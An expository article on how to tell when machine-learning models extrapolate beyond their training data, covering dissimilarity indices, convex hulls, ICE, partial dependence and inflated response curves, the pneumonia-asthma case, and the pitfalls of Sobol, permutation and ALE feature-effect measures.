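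Weighting by importance can hide a useful warning, as it does in the greenhouse when the two thermometers disagree. For the model that averages them, the nearest training point to (0.9, 0.1) is (0.5, 0.5), and the index is 1.2. The model x1 ignores the second thermometer, so x2 has an importance of zero. The weighted distance from the input to the training point (0.9, 0.9) is therefore zero, and so is the index. The model does give the same output at both points, but if the first thermometer now hangs next to a heater and the correct answer is 0.1, the prediction is wrong by 0.8.

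### Whether the flagged areas have larger errors

Meyer and Pebesma tested their method on 972 simulated prediction tasks. They invented quantities that depend on Europe's climate, sampled each at 25 to 100 places, fitted random forests and compared the predictions with the known values everywhere else. The prediction error matched the cross-validation error on average inside the area of applicability and was much larger outside it.

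In one of these tasks, the model had 50 training points and predicted a quantity that ranged from 0 to 1. Its root-mean-square error was 0.08 in cross-validation, 0.07 inside the area and 0.44 outside it. The dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with the size of the error across the map, or 0.62 without the importance weights. Disagreement between the trees in the forest, a common measure of uncertainty, had a different pattern from the error. This is unsurprising, since trees that all level off outside the data may agree closely there.

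The index was less successful at ranking inputs within the area of applicability. When Meyer and Pebesma used it to estimate the error there, the estimates explained an average of only 21% of the variation in the true error across the 972 tasks. The simulations also favoured the method, because the climate variables fully determined each quantity and the relation never changed. Meyer and Pebesma point out in their 2020 preprint that the index will be less closely related to the error when the variables are poor predictors.

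The boundary depends on how the analyst divides the data into cross-validation folds. In a second version of the example, the training data were 500 points in 50 tight clusters. Random folds put close neighbours on both sides of each split, which gave a cross-validation error of 0.019 and a small area of applicability. Holding out whole clusters gave an error of 0.036 and a much larger area. The true errors inside the two areas were 0.022 and 0.046, so each estimate was roughly right for its own area, but using the first estimate for the second area would understate the error there.

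Rescaling a variable can also move the boundary. Replacing rainfall with its logarithm doesn't change a random forest's fit, because trees use only the order of the values, but the preprint notes that it can change the area of applicability considerably. The preprint also notes that a single isolated training point can make the whole region around it count as familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes later software that addresses this by also counting how many training points lie within the cut-off distance.

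### Images, text and the convex hull

These methods suit models with a modest number of variables. For inputs with many more, such as photographs with thousands of pixels, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) argue in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* that the usual distinction between interpolation and extrapolation is no longer useful. They define interpolation as prediction inside the *convex hull* of the training data, which is the set of all weighted averages of the training points with no negative weights. For points on a flat page, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them.

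According to a theorem about points spread evenly through a ball in d dimensions, as d grows, a new point almost certainly falls outside the hull of the training points unless there are more than about 2^(d/2)/d of them. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) gives the intuition that most of a high-dimensional volume lies near its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of a ball's volume is in the outermost 5% of its radius, so almost every new point lies farther out than the others in some direction.

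Checking whether each feature is within its training range is a far more lenient test than checking whether the input is within the convex hull of the training data. With 1,000 training samples and 100 independent features, a new input from the same distribution falls within all 100 ranges with probability (999/1001)^100, or about 82%, but would almost never fall within the hull.

Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real images. The share of ordinary test images inside the training hull fell exponentially as they included more pixels. They then tried the activations of a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in case the network had arranged the images more compactly. With 10 of the network's 512 activations, 90% of ImageNet test images were inside the hull. With 20 the share was 26%, and with 30 it was 1%.

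Whether new inputs are likely to fall inside the hull of the training data depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing the data, not on how many underlying factors vary. Photographs of a cup on a turntable differ only in the angle, but their pixel values trace a curve that bends through many dimensions. Two-dimensional plots of the data can also mislead. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight common plotting methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, where no corner is in the hull of the others, and the plots made many corners look surrounded.

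These test images came from the same distribution as the training images, and image networks classify such images well. Knowing that an input is outside the hull is therefore almost no help in telling whether the prediction will be wrong. An ordinary test photograph may lie only slightly outside the hull, so the result doesn't show that networks can classify any unfamiliar image well. *Over-parameterization* (2022) describes the extrapolation in image classification as significant but limited. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) explains that the hull is also useless when there are more features than training samples, because it then lies in a flat slice of the space that new points almost always miss.

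The hull is still useful when there are fewer variables. When engineers search for the input with the best predicted outcome, they can end up with one where the model is wrong, so some restrict the search to the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (2024) cites Balestriero and colleagues as a reason to think this restriction may be too strict, and considers an enlarged hull instead.

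Balestriero and colleagues tested only images, but their argument should also apply to text, which language models represent with hundreds or thousands of numbers per word. Counting combinations leads to the same conclusion, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 sequences of 20 words, and an overlap mask would therefore flag nearly every new sentence. For images and text, a useful measure has to show how unusual an input is compared with ordinary held-back examples. Kang and colleagues, for example, measure how easily a second model distinguishes new inputs from training inputs.

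### Novel inputs and wrong predictions

A prediction at a novel input can still be correct. The straight line fitted to y = 2x is right at x = 15 if the relation continues, even though that input's MESS score is −50. Meyer and Pebesma's preprint gives another example, a random forest whose error doesn't rise as fast as the dissimilarity index beyond the last training point. They still advise treating such predictions as highly uncertain, because the training data provide no evidence about the relation there.

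A prediction can also be wrong at a familiar input, for example because the relation between inputs and outputs has changed since training. This happens when a laboratory adopts a new threshold for a positive result. Comparing new inputs with the training inputs cannot reveal such a change.

The spurious cue in Yu and colleagues' synthetic example is harder to notice. Both features vary less when E falls from 3 to 0.1, so the new inputs cluster near the centre of the training data. If the training set is reasonably large, MESS, the overlap mask, ExDet and the area of applicability would flag almost none of them. Yet the model's mean squared error on these inputs is about 40 times that of always predicting zero.

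## What do response curves show about unfamiliar inputs?

A map of novel conditions shows where a model will extrapolate, but not what it will predict there. Response curves can show these predictions by plotting the model's output as one feature varies. The values the analyst chooses for the other features largely determine what the plot can reveal about unfamiliar inputs.

### Averaged curves and individual curves

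Friedman (2001), in *Greedy Function Approximation*, introduced the *partial dependence plot*, which averages the predictions over the values that the other features take in the training data. Let x be the feature of interest and z all the other features together. If the N training rows have the values z₁ to z_N, the partial dependence at x is

PD(x) = [f(x, z₁) + f(x, z₂) + … + f(x, z_N)]/N.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed plotting the terms of this sum separately. Each training row then has its own *individual conditional expectation curve*, or ICE curve:

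ICE_i(x) = f(x, z_i).

The partial dependence plot is the average of these curves.

For example, suppose a model predicts the weekly growth of seedlings in millimetres from the litres of water w that a bed receives and the fraction c of clay in its soil:

f(w, c) = 8 + w(2 − 4c).

The training data consist of four beds. The table holds each bed's soil fixed and varies the water from 0 to 3 litres. Bold type marks the amount of water each bed actually received.

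| Bed | Clay fraction | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 8 | 10 | 12 | **14** |
| B | 0.25 | 8 | 9 | **10** | 11 |
| C | 0.75 | 8 | **7** | 6 | 5 |
| D | 1 | **8** | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Average | | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Each of the first four rows is an ICE curve, and the last row is the partial dependence plot. Water raises the prediction in sandy beds and lowers it in clay ones. These effects cancel in the partial dependence plot, so it is flat and could make the model seem to ignore water.

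They cancel only for this mixture of soils. If the gardener uses the same model in a garden where every bed is pure clay, the average prediction becomes 8 − 2w, which falls from 8 to 2 as the water increases. An analyst who already has the new inputs can therefore get a more relevant plot by averaging over them instead of the training rows.

Only four of the 16 predictions in the body of the table are for beds that occurred in training. For bed D, the model predicts 2 for a clay bed with 3 litres of water. The clay content and the amount of water are each within their training ranges, but the only pure clay bed in the data received no water. The ICE curve shows exactly what the model will predict for this new combination, but we would have to water a clay bed to find out whether the prediction is right.

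Friedman identified two cases in which the average loses no information about the shape of the effect. If the model is a sum a(x) + b(z), the ICE curves differ only in height, and if it is a product a(x)·b(z), they differ only by a constant factor. For other models, he suggested plotting the curves for a few randomly chosen training rows and comparing them with the average. He also plotted the prediction against pairs of features. In a model that predicted the titanium content of 13,317 garnets, the prediction hardly depended on gallium when zirconium was at its lowest, or on zirconium when gallium was at its lowest. As either one increased, the effect of the other grew.

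Plotting the model's predictions for the training rows against water mixes the effects of water and soil. In the garden, these predictions are 8, 7, 10 and 14 as the water increases, which suggests that water helps, but the wetter beds also contain less clay. Friedman's average avoids this problem by using the same set of soils at every amount of water. However, it includes combinations of soil and water that never occurred. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) identifies such combinations as a source of misleading plots when features are strongly correlated.

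Goldstein and colleagues showed this cancellation with boosted trees fitted to 1,000 simulated samples. One feature's effect on the answer had a slope of −5 when another feature was negative and +5 otherwise. The partial dependence plot was nearly flat, but the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. Such groups can be hard to see when the curves start at very different heights, so the researchers also subtract from each curve its value at a common point, usually the feature's lowest or highest observed value. Another version plots the slope of each curve, and the slopes spread out wherever the feature's effect depends on the other features.

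ICE curves can also show predictions for treatments that people didn't receive. Goldstein and colleagues modelled the depression scores of 156 patients after 15 weeks of either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. Each patient's line connects the predictions for the treatment they received and the one they didn't. The two treatments looked equivalent on average, but the predicted difference for individual patients ranged from 3 points in favour of therapy to 3 points in favour of the drug. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug.

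### Following a curve into an empty region

Partial dependence plots often have tick marks along the bottom showing how the plotted feature's training values are distributed. These marks can't show which combinations of feature values are missing from the training data. Goldstein and colleagues put a dot on each ICE curve at its row's actual value for the plotted feature. Where a stretch of similar curves has no dots, the model has no training data.

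The researchers tested this on simulated data with a deliberate gap. Two features, x1 and x2, ranged from −1 to 1, but no sample had positive values of both. The outcome was 10x1², plus 1 if x2 was at least zero, plus a little noise. The researchers fitted a random forest to 1,000 samples and plotted individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how the prediction for each sample changes as x1 varies. On the curves for samples with positive x2, the dots marking the actual values of x1 were all on the negative side. Where x1 was positive, these curves still rose roughly in proportion to x1², even though the model had no data there.

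Here the forest had carried over a pattern from the rows with negative x2, and the pattern happened to be right. The curves alone couldn't have shown that it was right. Goldstein and colleagues say that whether such extrapolation is desirable depends on the application.

The researchers found a less convincing extrapolation in their model of wine quality, a small neural network trained on 11 chemical measurements of about 5,000 Portuguese white wines. The partial dependence plot rose steadily with pH. For many low-alcohol wines, however, the individual curves first fell and then rose, and there were no dots on the rising part. The researchers think the trend among high-alcohol wines probably caused the rise. This matters to anyone planning to use the network on low-alcohol wines with a high pH, but the average curve doesn't show it.

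A pattern in the curves may also be due to chance. This doesn't matter to someone forecasting the model's output, since the pattern will affect its predictions either way. It does matter to someone asking whether the pattern exists in the world, and Goldstein and colleagues offer a visual test for one such pattern, an interaction between two groups of features. They generate 19 artificial datasets with no interaction between the groups, fit the same kind of model to each, and hide the real plot among the 19 others. A viewer guessing at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The artificial datasets use the same inputs as the real one, so a positive result is evidence of an interaction where there is data, but doesn't show what happens where there is none.

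### A simulated species with missing combinations

Zurell and colleagues studied what happens when ecologists rely on ordinary response curves before applying a model to new conditions. They invented a species that was most likely to occur at intermediate temperatures and became more common as woodland cover increased. Because they had written the rule, they could check a model's predictions against the truth everywhere, including where they had withheld data.

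They drew 1,000 samples in each of several situations and turned the probability at each sampled site into a presence or an absence at random. In one situation the samples covered every combination of temperature and woodland. In another they covered the full range of each variable, but some combinations were missing, including some where the species could live. The researchers then fitted two models:

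- An *additive model* with a smooth spline curve for each variable. The model adds the curves together and converts the sum into a probability.
- Boosted regression trees with a single split per tree, so that these too added up separate effects of temperature and woodland.

The additive model and the boosted trees both recovered the true pattern when the samples covered every combination of conditions. When some combinations were missing, the additive model continued its trends into the gap, while the boosted trees levelled off. The trees' predictions were inaccurate at high woodland cover, especially where the temperature was also far from the species' optimum. Trees with more splits extrapolated similarly.

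The partial dependence plots showed little sign of these errors. Zurell and colleagues drew each curve by holding the other variable at its average, as ecologists often do instead of averaging the predictions. The temperature curve described sites with average woodland, and the woodland curve described sites with an average temperature. Neither curve covered sites with dense woodland and an unsuitable temperature, where the errors were largest. A three-dimensional plot of the prediction against both variables showed the problem, but such a plot works only for models with two variables.

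The simulation suited the additive model because Zurell and colleagues generated the species with a logistic regression, which also adds up effects and converts the sum into a probability. Continuing the trend was therefore likely to be right. If the species had abruptly disappeared from very dense woodland, the additive model would have been wrong in the gap as well.

### Inflated response curves

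For models with more variables, Zurell and colleagues proposed *inflated response curves*. The analyst draws many curves for the same feature, with the other features held at extreme values as well as typical ones:

1. Choose one feature and vary it over its full range.
2. For every other feature, take six values from the training data: the minimum, the lower quartile, the median, the mean, the upper quartile and the maximum.
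3. Form combinations of these values. Five other features give 6⁵ = 7,776 combinations, so draw a smaller representative set if necessary.
4. Plot one curve for each combination.
5. Use the environmental overlap mask to mark which parts of each curve correspond to combinations in the training data, for example with solid lines for familiar conditions and dotted lines for novel ones.

Zurell and colleagues use *Latin hypercube sampling* for the third step, which spreads a limited number of combinations evenly over the levels of every feature. With 150 combinations and six levels, each level of each feature appears about 25 times. Choosing combinations entirely at random could leave some levels almost unused.

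In the garden example, the curve is 8 + 2w when the clay fraction is held at its minimum and 8 − 2w when it is held at its maximum. An ordinary curve, with the clay fraction at its average of 0.5, is flat. The inflated plot would also show most of the pure-clay curve as a dotted line, because the only pure-clay bed in the data had no water.

Inflated curves extend further from the training data than ICE curves do. Every point on an ICE curve differs from some training row in at most one feature, but a new environment may change several features at once. For example, a valley could become hotter, drier and more densely wooded, a combination that no one-feature change to today's sites would produce. Inflated curves can include this combination, but they can also include conditions that will never occur, so the analyst has to judge which dotted lines matter.

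Inflated curves are useful even for an additive model, because the same effect can change the predicted probability by different amounts at different sites. Such models usually add effects to the *log-odds*, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability. Suppose a warmer climate lowers the log-odds that a bird is present by 2. The probability falls from 98% to 88% at a site where the log-odds were 4, but from 50% to 12% at a site where they were 0. A single curve at average conditions shows only one of the many possible declines.

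### Black grouse in Switzerland

Zurell and colleagues then applied the method to real data on the black grouse, a bird found in the Swiss Alps. They again compared an additive model with boosted trees, this time using six environmental variables. The sample covered a wide range of each variable but only some of the possible combinations.

For 2001, the two models produced similar maps of where the bird was likely to live. The researchers then gave both models a climate projection for 2100, in which Switzerland was on average 7.7 °C warmer and had 48 mm more precipitation, and the resulting maps differed substantially. They used the overlap mask to divide each map into familiar and novel conditions, and found that the main differences were in the novel ones.

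The inflated response curves showed that the two models behaved very differently in combinations outside the sample, particularly at high temperatures. The conventional curves had not made this disagreement evident. Someone who had plotted the inflated curves in 2001 could have predicted, without the climate projection, that the models would diverge in a much warmer climate.

The curves alone could not show which model to trust. Zurell and colleagues preferred the additive model because its curves better matched ecological theory, which suggests that a species' response to temperature should decline gradually as it approaches its physiological limits. This argument depends on knowledge about animals that neither model contained. It also supports only a general shape of curve and does not establish how quickly grouse will disappear as the climate warms. Zurell and colleagues warn that the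 result is not a general recommendation for additive models, which do not always extrapolate well.

When two models disagree about an input, at least one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree, since models fitted to the same data can share a mistake. Comparing curves is therefore better for finding predictions to distrust than for confirming that a prediction is safe. Combining models can also hide a disagreement. *Species Distribution Response Curves* describes software that calculates a curve for each model in an ensemble and then combines the curves point by point. For the grouse, averaging the two models would give a single intermediate curve at high temperatures, so plotting each model's curve separately is also useful.

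### Comparing curves with new observations

The grouse forecast for 2100 can't be checked yet, but researchers have tested the same kinds of models on new survey data for other species. *Performance evaluation of cetacean species distribution models developed using generalized additive models* compares additive models with boosted trees, using whale and dolphin surveys from 1991 to 2014. The two kinds of model relied on similar variables, and their response curves had similar general trends. The boosted trees fitted the data better, but they predicted worse than the additive models when the researchers used 2014 as a novel year. Comparing general trends can miss differences in detail, and it doesn't show how often the new year's conditions will fall where the curves differ.

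Models with similar test scores can have different response curves. *Determinants of habitat suitability models transferability across geographically disjunct populations* compared models of a European viper built with two different sets of environmental variables. The models did about equally well, both within the population used for fitting and when transferred to another. But their inflated response curves showed somewhat different relations between the environment and the snake's presence, and their maps differed outside the current ranges of the French and Italian populations. Inspecting the curves therefore gave a reason for caution that was not apparent from the test scores, although the comparison doesn't settle which set of maps is right.

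New fieldwork can settle such disagreements. *Field validation of multiple species distribution models shows variation in performance* describes how researchers looked for the Asian tiger mosquito at the edge of its spreading range, in places where several models disagreed about whether it would be present. From July to September, an additive model and MaxEnt were the most consistently accurate. The additive model had a lower AUC than the machine-learning methods on held-back data. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen place with the species above one without it. In the field, the additive model still predicted the mosquito too often throughout the season.

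Zurell and colleagues had also left open whether models that include interactions transfer better. Interactions make ICE curves differ in shape, as water and clay do in the garden. *Interaction Effects Do Not Consistently Improve the Transferability of Species Distribution Models* tests this question on hundreds of species, including plants, reptiles, birds and bats. The researchers used boosted trees and MaxEnt because interactions can be switched on or off in both, and they evaluated the models on independent records. They had expected interactions to help by letting a model account for more context, but the benefit was inconsistent. An interaction clearly visible in a model's curves may therefore not help the model predict in a new environment.

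### A true pattern that would endanger patients

A response curve can also reveal a danger in a region with plenty of data. In the best-known example, a mid-1990s project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, reaching an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. But another method, which produced readable rules, had linked a history of asthma to a *lower* risk of dying of pneumonia.

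In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that doctors considered these patients to be at very high risk and usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment was effective enough to bring their death rate below that of the others. Caruana (2017) adds in *Transparent ML* that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner.

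Suppose, using invented figures, that 6% of pneumonia patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die without it, while the death rate among all pneumonia patients is 11%. A model that predicts 6% for the asthma patients is accurate as long as doctors keep treating them the same way. If the hospital uses the prediction to send them home, their death rate rises to 20%, because using the model has changed the relation between the inputs and the outcome. Testing on held-back records from the same hospital won't reveal the problem, because those patients also received intensive care, so a model that predicts the lower risk scores better.

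The project's researchers decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew several ways to deal with asthma, such as removing it from the inputs or leaving asthma patients out of the training data. But they worried that the networks had probably learned other patterns of this kind that nobody could see. They chose logistic regression instead, where they could simply change the weight on asthma.

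Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that is both accurate and easy to plot. The data covered 14,199 patients, about 11% of whom had died, and described each patient with 46 features. The model adds up a separate function of each feature, plus functions of ten pairs of features:

log-odds of death = b + f₁(x₁) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆) + (ten functions of pairs).

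The model had an AUC of 0.857 on held-out patients, slightly better than random forests (0.846) and logistic regression (0.843). Together, the 46 curves and ten two-feature plots show the whole model except the constant b. Because they don't average over other features, they can't hide effects that cancel out.

The curves can be read as changes in risk. A baseline death rate of 10% corresponds to log-odds of about −2.2. If everything else is average, being under 50 adds about −0.27, which lowers the risk to 7.8%, and being 86 adds about +0.35, which raises it to 13.6%. The asthma plot showed a negative contribution, the same pattern as in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, like those with asthma, receive earlier and more aggressive care. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical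 Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the researchers believe the original neural networks had also learned the chest-pain pattern, but nobody had known to look for it because the rule-based method had not picked it up.

Whether the asthma curve is a fault depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the model good for a health insurer, which wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. The curve is the same in both cases, so a reader can't see the danger without knowing how hospitals treat asthma and what the prediction will be used for.

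Other curves reflected how the hospital recorded its data. The plot for heart rate was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute, but the data contained no patients with recorded rates in that range, so the flat line isn't evidence that the model found no difference in risk there. The hospital entered 0 for any rate that was normal or hadn't been measured, which accounted for 91% of patients. If another hospital entered the actual rates, most of its patients would fall in a range where the model had no training data, although a range check would pass them. For blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, an unmeasured level lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors don't order the test for patients who look healthy. The model would lose that cue at a hospital that tests everyone.

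The shape of a curve is sometimes a clue to such causes. Predicted risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the first jump may reflect retirement and changes in health insurance, and that the second may arise because doctors treat patients over 85 differently, or may be an artefact of the model. Caruana later advised being wary of jumps at round numbers, which almost always result from human behaviour or policy. A jump caused by a retirement rule is unlikely to stay at the same age in a country with a different rule. A smoother model fitted to the same data did not capture this kind of detail, so anyone inspecting its curve would have had less warning.

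An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. The expert can't get the correct height for the new curve from the records, because they contain few asthma patients who went without intensive care. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading the curves as causal effects. Adding or removing a feature and retraining the model can change the curves for correlated features. For example, retraining without asthma could shift part of its effect to a related feature, such as wheezing or chronic lung disease.

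This kind of review becomes much harder as the number of features grows. Caruana and colleagues built a similar model from the records of 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. It used 3,956 features and had more than 4,000 terms, each with its own plot. They examined only the six terms that contributed most to the predicted risk for each of three patients.

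## When do response curves and sensitivity scores give false reassurance?

A flat response curve or a low sensitivity score suggests that the model barely uses a feature. Someone about to move the model to a new environment may then stop worrying about how that feature will change there. That can be a mistake even if the software calculated the plot or score correctly.

### Effects that cancel in the average

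Take the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2, and suppose that x2 is +1 in half of the training rows and −1 in the other half. The partial dependence plot for x1, which averages the predictions over those values of x2, is

PD(x1) = ½·x1·(+1) + ½·x1·(−1) = 0.

The plot for x1 is flat, but in an environment where x2 is always +1, the model f = x1·x2 becomes f = x1, so each unit of x1 adds 1 to the prediction. If x1 averages zero in training, the plot for x2 is flat too, and someone who looked at both plots could conclude that the model ignores both inputs.

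*On the Robustness of Global Feature Effect Explanations* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) gives a limit on how far such a curve can move when the data change. If every prediction lies between −B and B, changing the distribution of the other features moves the partial dependence at any point by at most 2B·d. The term d is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any event. In the example, the share of rows with x2 = +1 rises from 50% to 100%, so d = 0.5. If x1 stays between −1 and 1, then B = 1 and the limit is 2 × 1 × 0.5 = 1. The curve reaches this limit at x1 = 1, where it moves from 0 to 1.

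Real curves may move much less. Baniecki and colleagues searched for the dataset changes that would move a neural network's curves the most. They could usually find a change that drastically altered the curve of a network that predicts diabetes, but often could not for a network trained on synthetic data.

Individual curves would reveal the problem with x1·x2, but not which other feature is responsible. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, suggest identifying it by plotting the prediction against two features at once. With 20 features there are 190 such plots, and even these can miss interactions among three features. If the model is x1·x2·x3 and x3 is equally often +1 and −1, the plot for x1 and x2 is flat.

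Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, measure how much a set of curves leaves out. They read each feature's effect off its curve, add the effects and compare the sum with the model's prediction on held-out rows. They prove that when the features are independent, the summed partial dependence curves have the smallest mean squared error of any additive approximation to the model. Any variation that the sum fails to reproduce must then come from interactions, as all of it does for x1·x2.

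When features depend on each other, the sum of the partial dependence curves is no longer the best approximation of the model. On 13 real datasets, other explanation methods reproduced the model better than partial dependence did in 48% of comparisons. To check for dependence, Selbæk and Hammer propose fitting a weight for each curve by least squares. A clear improvement on held-out rows suggests that the features are dependent, although noisy curves can also cause an improvement. They also deliberately damaged some explanations and found that several established measures of explanation quality were unreliable. Two of these measures, which reward simplicity, gave the damaged version a better score.

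Response curves can reproduce a model's predictions well on the training data and still hide an interaction that is rare there. Suppose a model predicts x1 in 99% of the training rows, but predicts −x1 in the 1% where a switch is on. If x1 averages zero and is independent of the switch, its partial dependence has a slope of 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98, and the curves reproduce 0.98², or 96%, of the variation in the predictions. In an environment where the switch is always on, the model's predictions have a slope of −1 in x1.

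### Features that hardly varied in training

Scores for a feature's influence also depend on the data. *Variance-based sensitivity*, often called Sobol sensitivity after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measures how much of the variation in a model's predictions comes from each feature. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, review its two standard forms:

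main effect of x_j = Var(E[f | x_j])

total effect of x_j = E[Var(f | all the other features)]

The main effect of x_j is the variance of the average prediction as x_j changes. The total effect is the variance that remains, on average, once all the other features are known. Dividing either by the variance of f expresses it as a percentage. If the features are independent, the total effect includes every interaction that involves x_j, and the main effect includes none. For x1·x2, with x1 and x2 independent and both averaging zero, each feature has a main effect of 0% and a total effect of 100%. The gap between the main and total effects reveals the interaction that the partial dependence plots missed.

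The total effect can still be misleading about a feature that hardly varied in training. Consider the model

f(x1, x2) = x1 + 10·x2,

with independent features. In training, x1 has a standard deviation of 1 and x2 has one of 0.01. Their contributions to the variance are 1² = 1 and (10 × 0.01)² = 0.01, so x2 accounts for about 1% of it. The table keeps the model and x1 the same and changes only the spread of x2.

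| Standard deviation of x2 | Share of variance from x1 | Share of variance from x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.03 | 92% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1% | 99% |

An analyst who saw only the first row might leave x2 out of a shift assessment or not check its sensor. The weight of 10 is a better warning here because it doesn't depend on how much x2 varied. Most models don't have such a weight to read, but the analyst can recalculate the score with a wider spread or find the spread at which x2 would begin to matter.

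That calculation has to use the fitted model. The training data contain x2 values only between about −0.03 and 0.03, so a random forest trained on them would level off beyond that range, and the contribution of x2 could reach only about −0.3 or +0.3. Even if x2 had a standard deviation of 1, it would account for less than a tenth of the variance in the forest's predictions. If the true relation continued beyond the training range, those predictions would be badly wrong, even though the low score would correctly show how little they respond to x2.

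Features that offset each other create a similar problem. Zhu and Apley consider a linear model with equal weights on two features that have a strong negative correlation. For example, if f = x1 + x2, each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.95, the variance of the predictions is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.95 = 0.1. A score that divides this variance equally gives each feature only 0.05. If the correlation disappears, the variance rises to 2 and each feature gets 1, twenty times as much. In a model of a building's temperature, outdoor cold and heating might offset each other this way until the thermostat fails. Zhu and Apley therefore argue that when a model adds up separate effects, each feature's score should depend only on its own effect.

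### Shuffling correlated features

*Permutation importance* measures how much a model's error increases when the analyst shuffles one feature's values among the rows. It was originally a method for random forests, but it works with any model. If L is the error on one row, the importance of feature j is the sum over all rows of

L(y, prediction with feature j shuffled) − L(y, original prediction).

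Hooker and Mentch show that for a linear model fitted by least squares, permuting feature x_j increases the squared error by an average of 2β²·Var(x_j) per row, where β is the feature's weight. In the model x1 + 10·x2, this gives 2 for x1 and 0.02 for x2, so permutation importance depends on the spread of the training data in the same way as Sobol sensitivity. Correlation between the features doesn't affect the linear model's score, but it can greatly affect the scores of more flexible models.

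Hooker and Mentch demonstrated this with simulated data in which they knew the true effect of every feature. There were ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the outcome was

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + a little noise.

All the features were independent in one version, while x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 in the other. In each of 50 runs, the researchers generated 2,000 observations, fitted a random forest, a neural network and a linear model, and ranked the features by permutation importance.

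All three models ranked the features correctly when the features were independent, but only the linear model did when they were correlated. The forest and the network ranked x1 and x2 above x3, x4 and x5, although all five have the same true effect. They often also ranked x1 and x2 above x9, which has a larger effect. In further simulations, larger samples removed the distortion when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

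Shuffling a feature can distort its importance score because it breaks the feature's relation to the others. If x1 and x2 normally rise together, shuffling x2 pairs high values of x1 with low values of x2. The model has to extrapolate to these unfamiliar combinations, and its predictions there affect the score. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling pregnancy would create pregnant men.

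The same effect appeared in a simpler case, where y depended only on x1, and x2 had a correlation of 0.9 with x1. Near the data, the forest's predictions correctly depended almost entirely on x1. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other is low, they depended on both. At (0.9, 0.1), a tree that reaches the corner by splitting on x1 predicts about 0.9, and a tree that reaches it by splitting on x2 predicts about 0.1. If half the trees take each route, the forest predicts about 0.5. Shuffling x2 moves points into these corners and changes their predictions, which makes x2 look important although it has no effect on y.

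The problem was different for the 100 neural networks that Hooker and Mentch fitted, whose predictions varied much more in the corners with no data than near the data. Large errors in either direction increase the importance score.

The choice of sensitivity score can also change a feature's ranking on real data. Hooker and Mentch used a random forest to predict hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked as important when they shuffled it and used the existing forest, but as quite unimportant when they fitted a new forest to the shuffled data. An analyst who used the first ranking to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year, which could have harmed later predictions.

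### Accumulated local effects

Like shuffling, partial dependence plots can include combinations that never occurred. To avoid this, Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, proposed *accumulated local effects*, or ALE. The method measures the effect of a small change in a feature, using only rows that already have about the right value, and then adds these small effects together. For a smooth model,

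ALE(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂x_j | x_j = z] dz − constant,

where the integral runs from the lowest training value of x_j up to x. In practice, the analyst does the following:

1. Divide the feature's training range into intervals that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, calculate the prediction with the feature at the interval's upper end, and subtract the prediction with it at the lower end. Leave the other features unchanged.
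3. Average these differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

Taking differences removes the direct contribution of the other features. Suppose f = x1 + x2², and x2 is nearly equal to x1 in training. If we simply averaged the predictions for rows near each value of x1, we would get about x1 + x1², which mixes the two effects. In step 2, however, x2² appears in both predictions and cancels:

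(upper + x2²) − (lower + x2²) = upper − lower.

The ALE curve for x1 is therefore a straight line with a slope of 1, as it should be.

Apley tested the method on this function by fitting a regression tree with 100 leaves to 200 points scattered closely around the line x2 = x1. At low values of x1, the partial dependence plot was much too high because it included predictions for low x1 and high x2, where the tree had no data and overestimated the function. The ALE curves were close to the true effects of both features.

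*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) advises against partial dependence plots when features are highly correlated, and *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends accumulated local effects (ALE) plots in that case.

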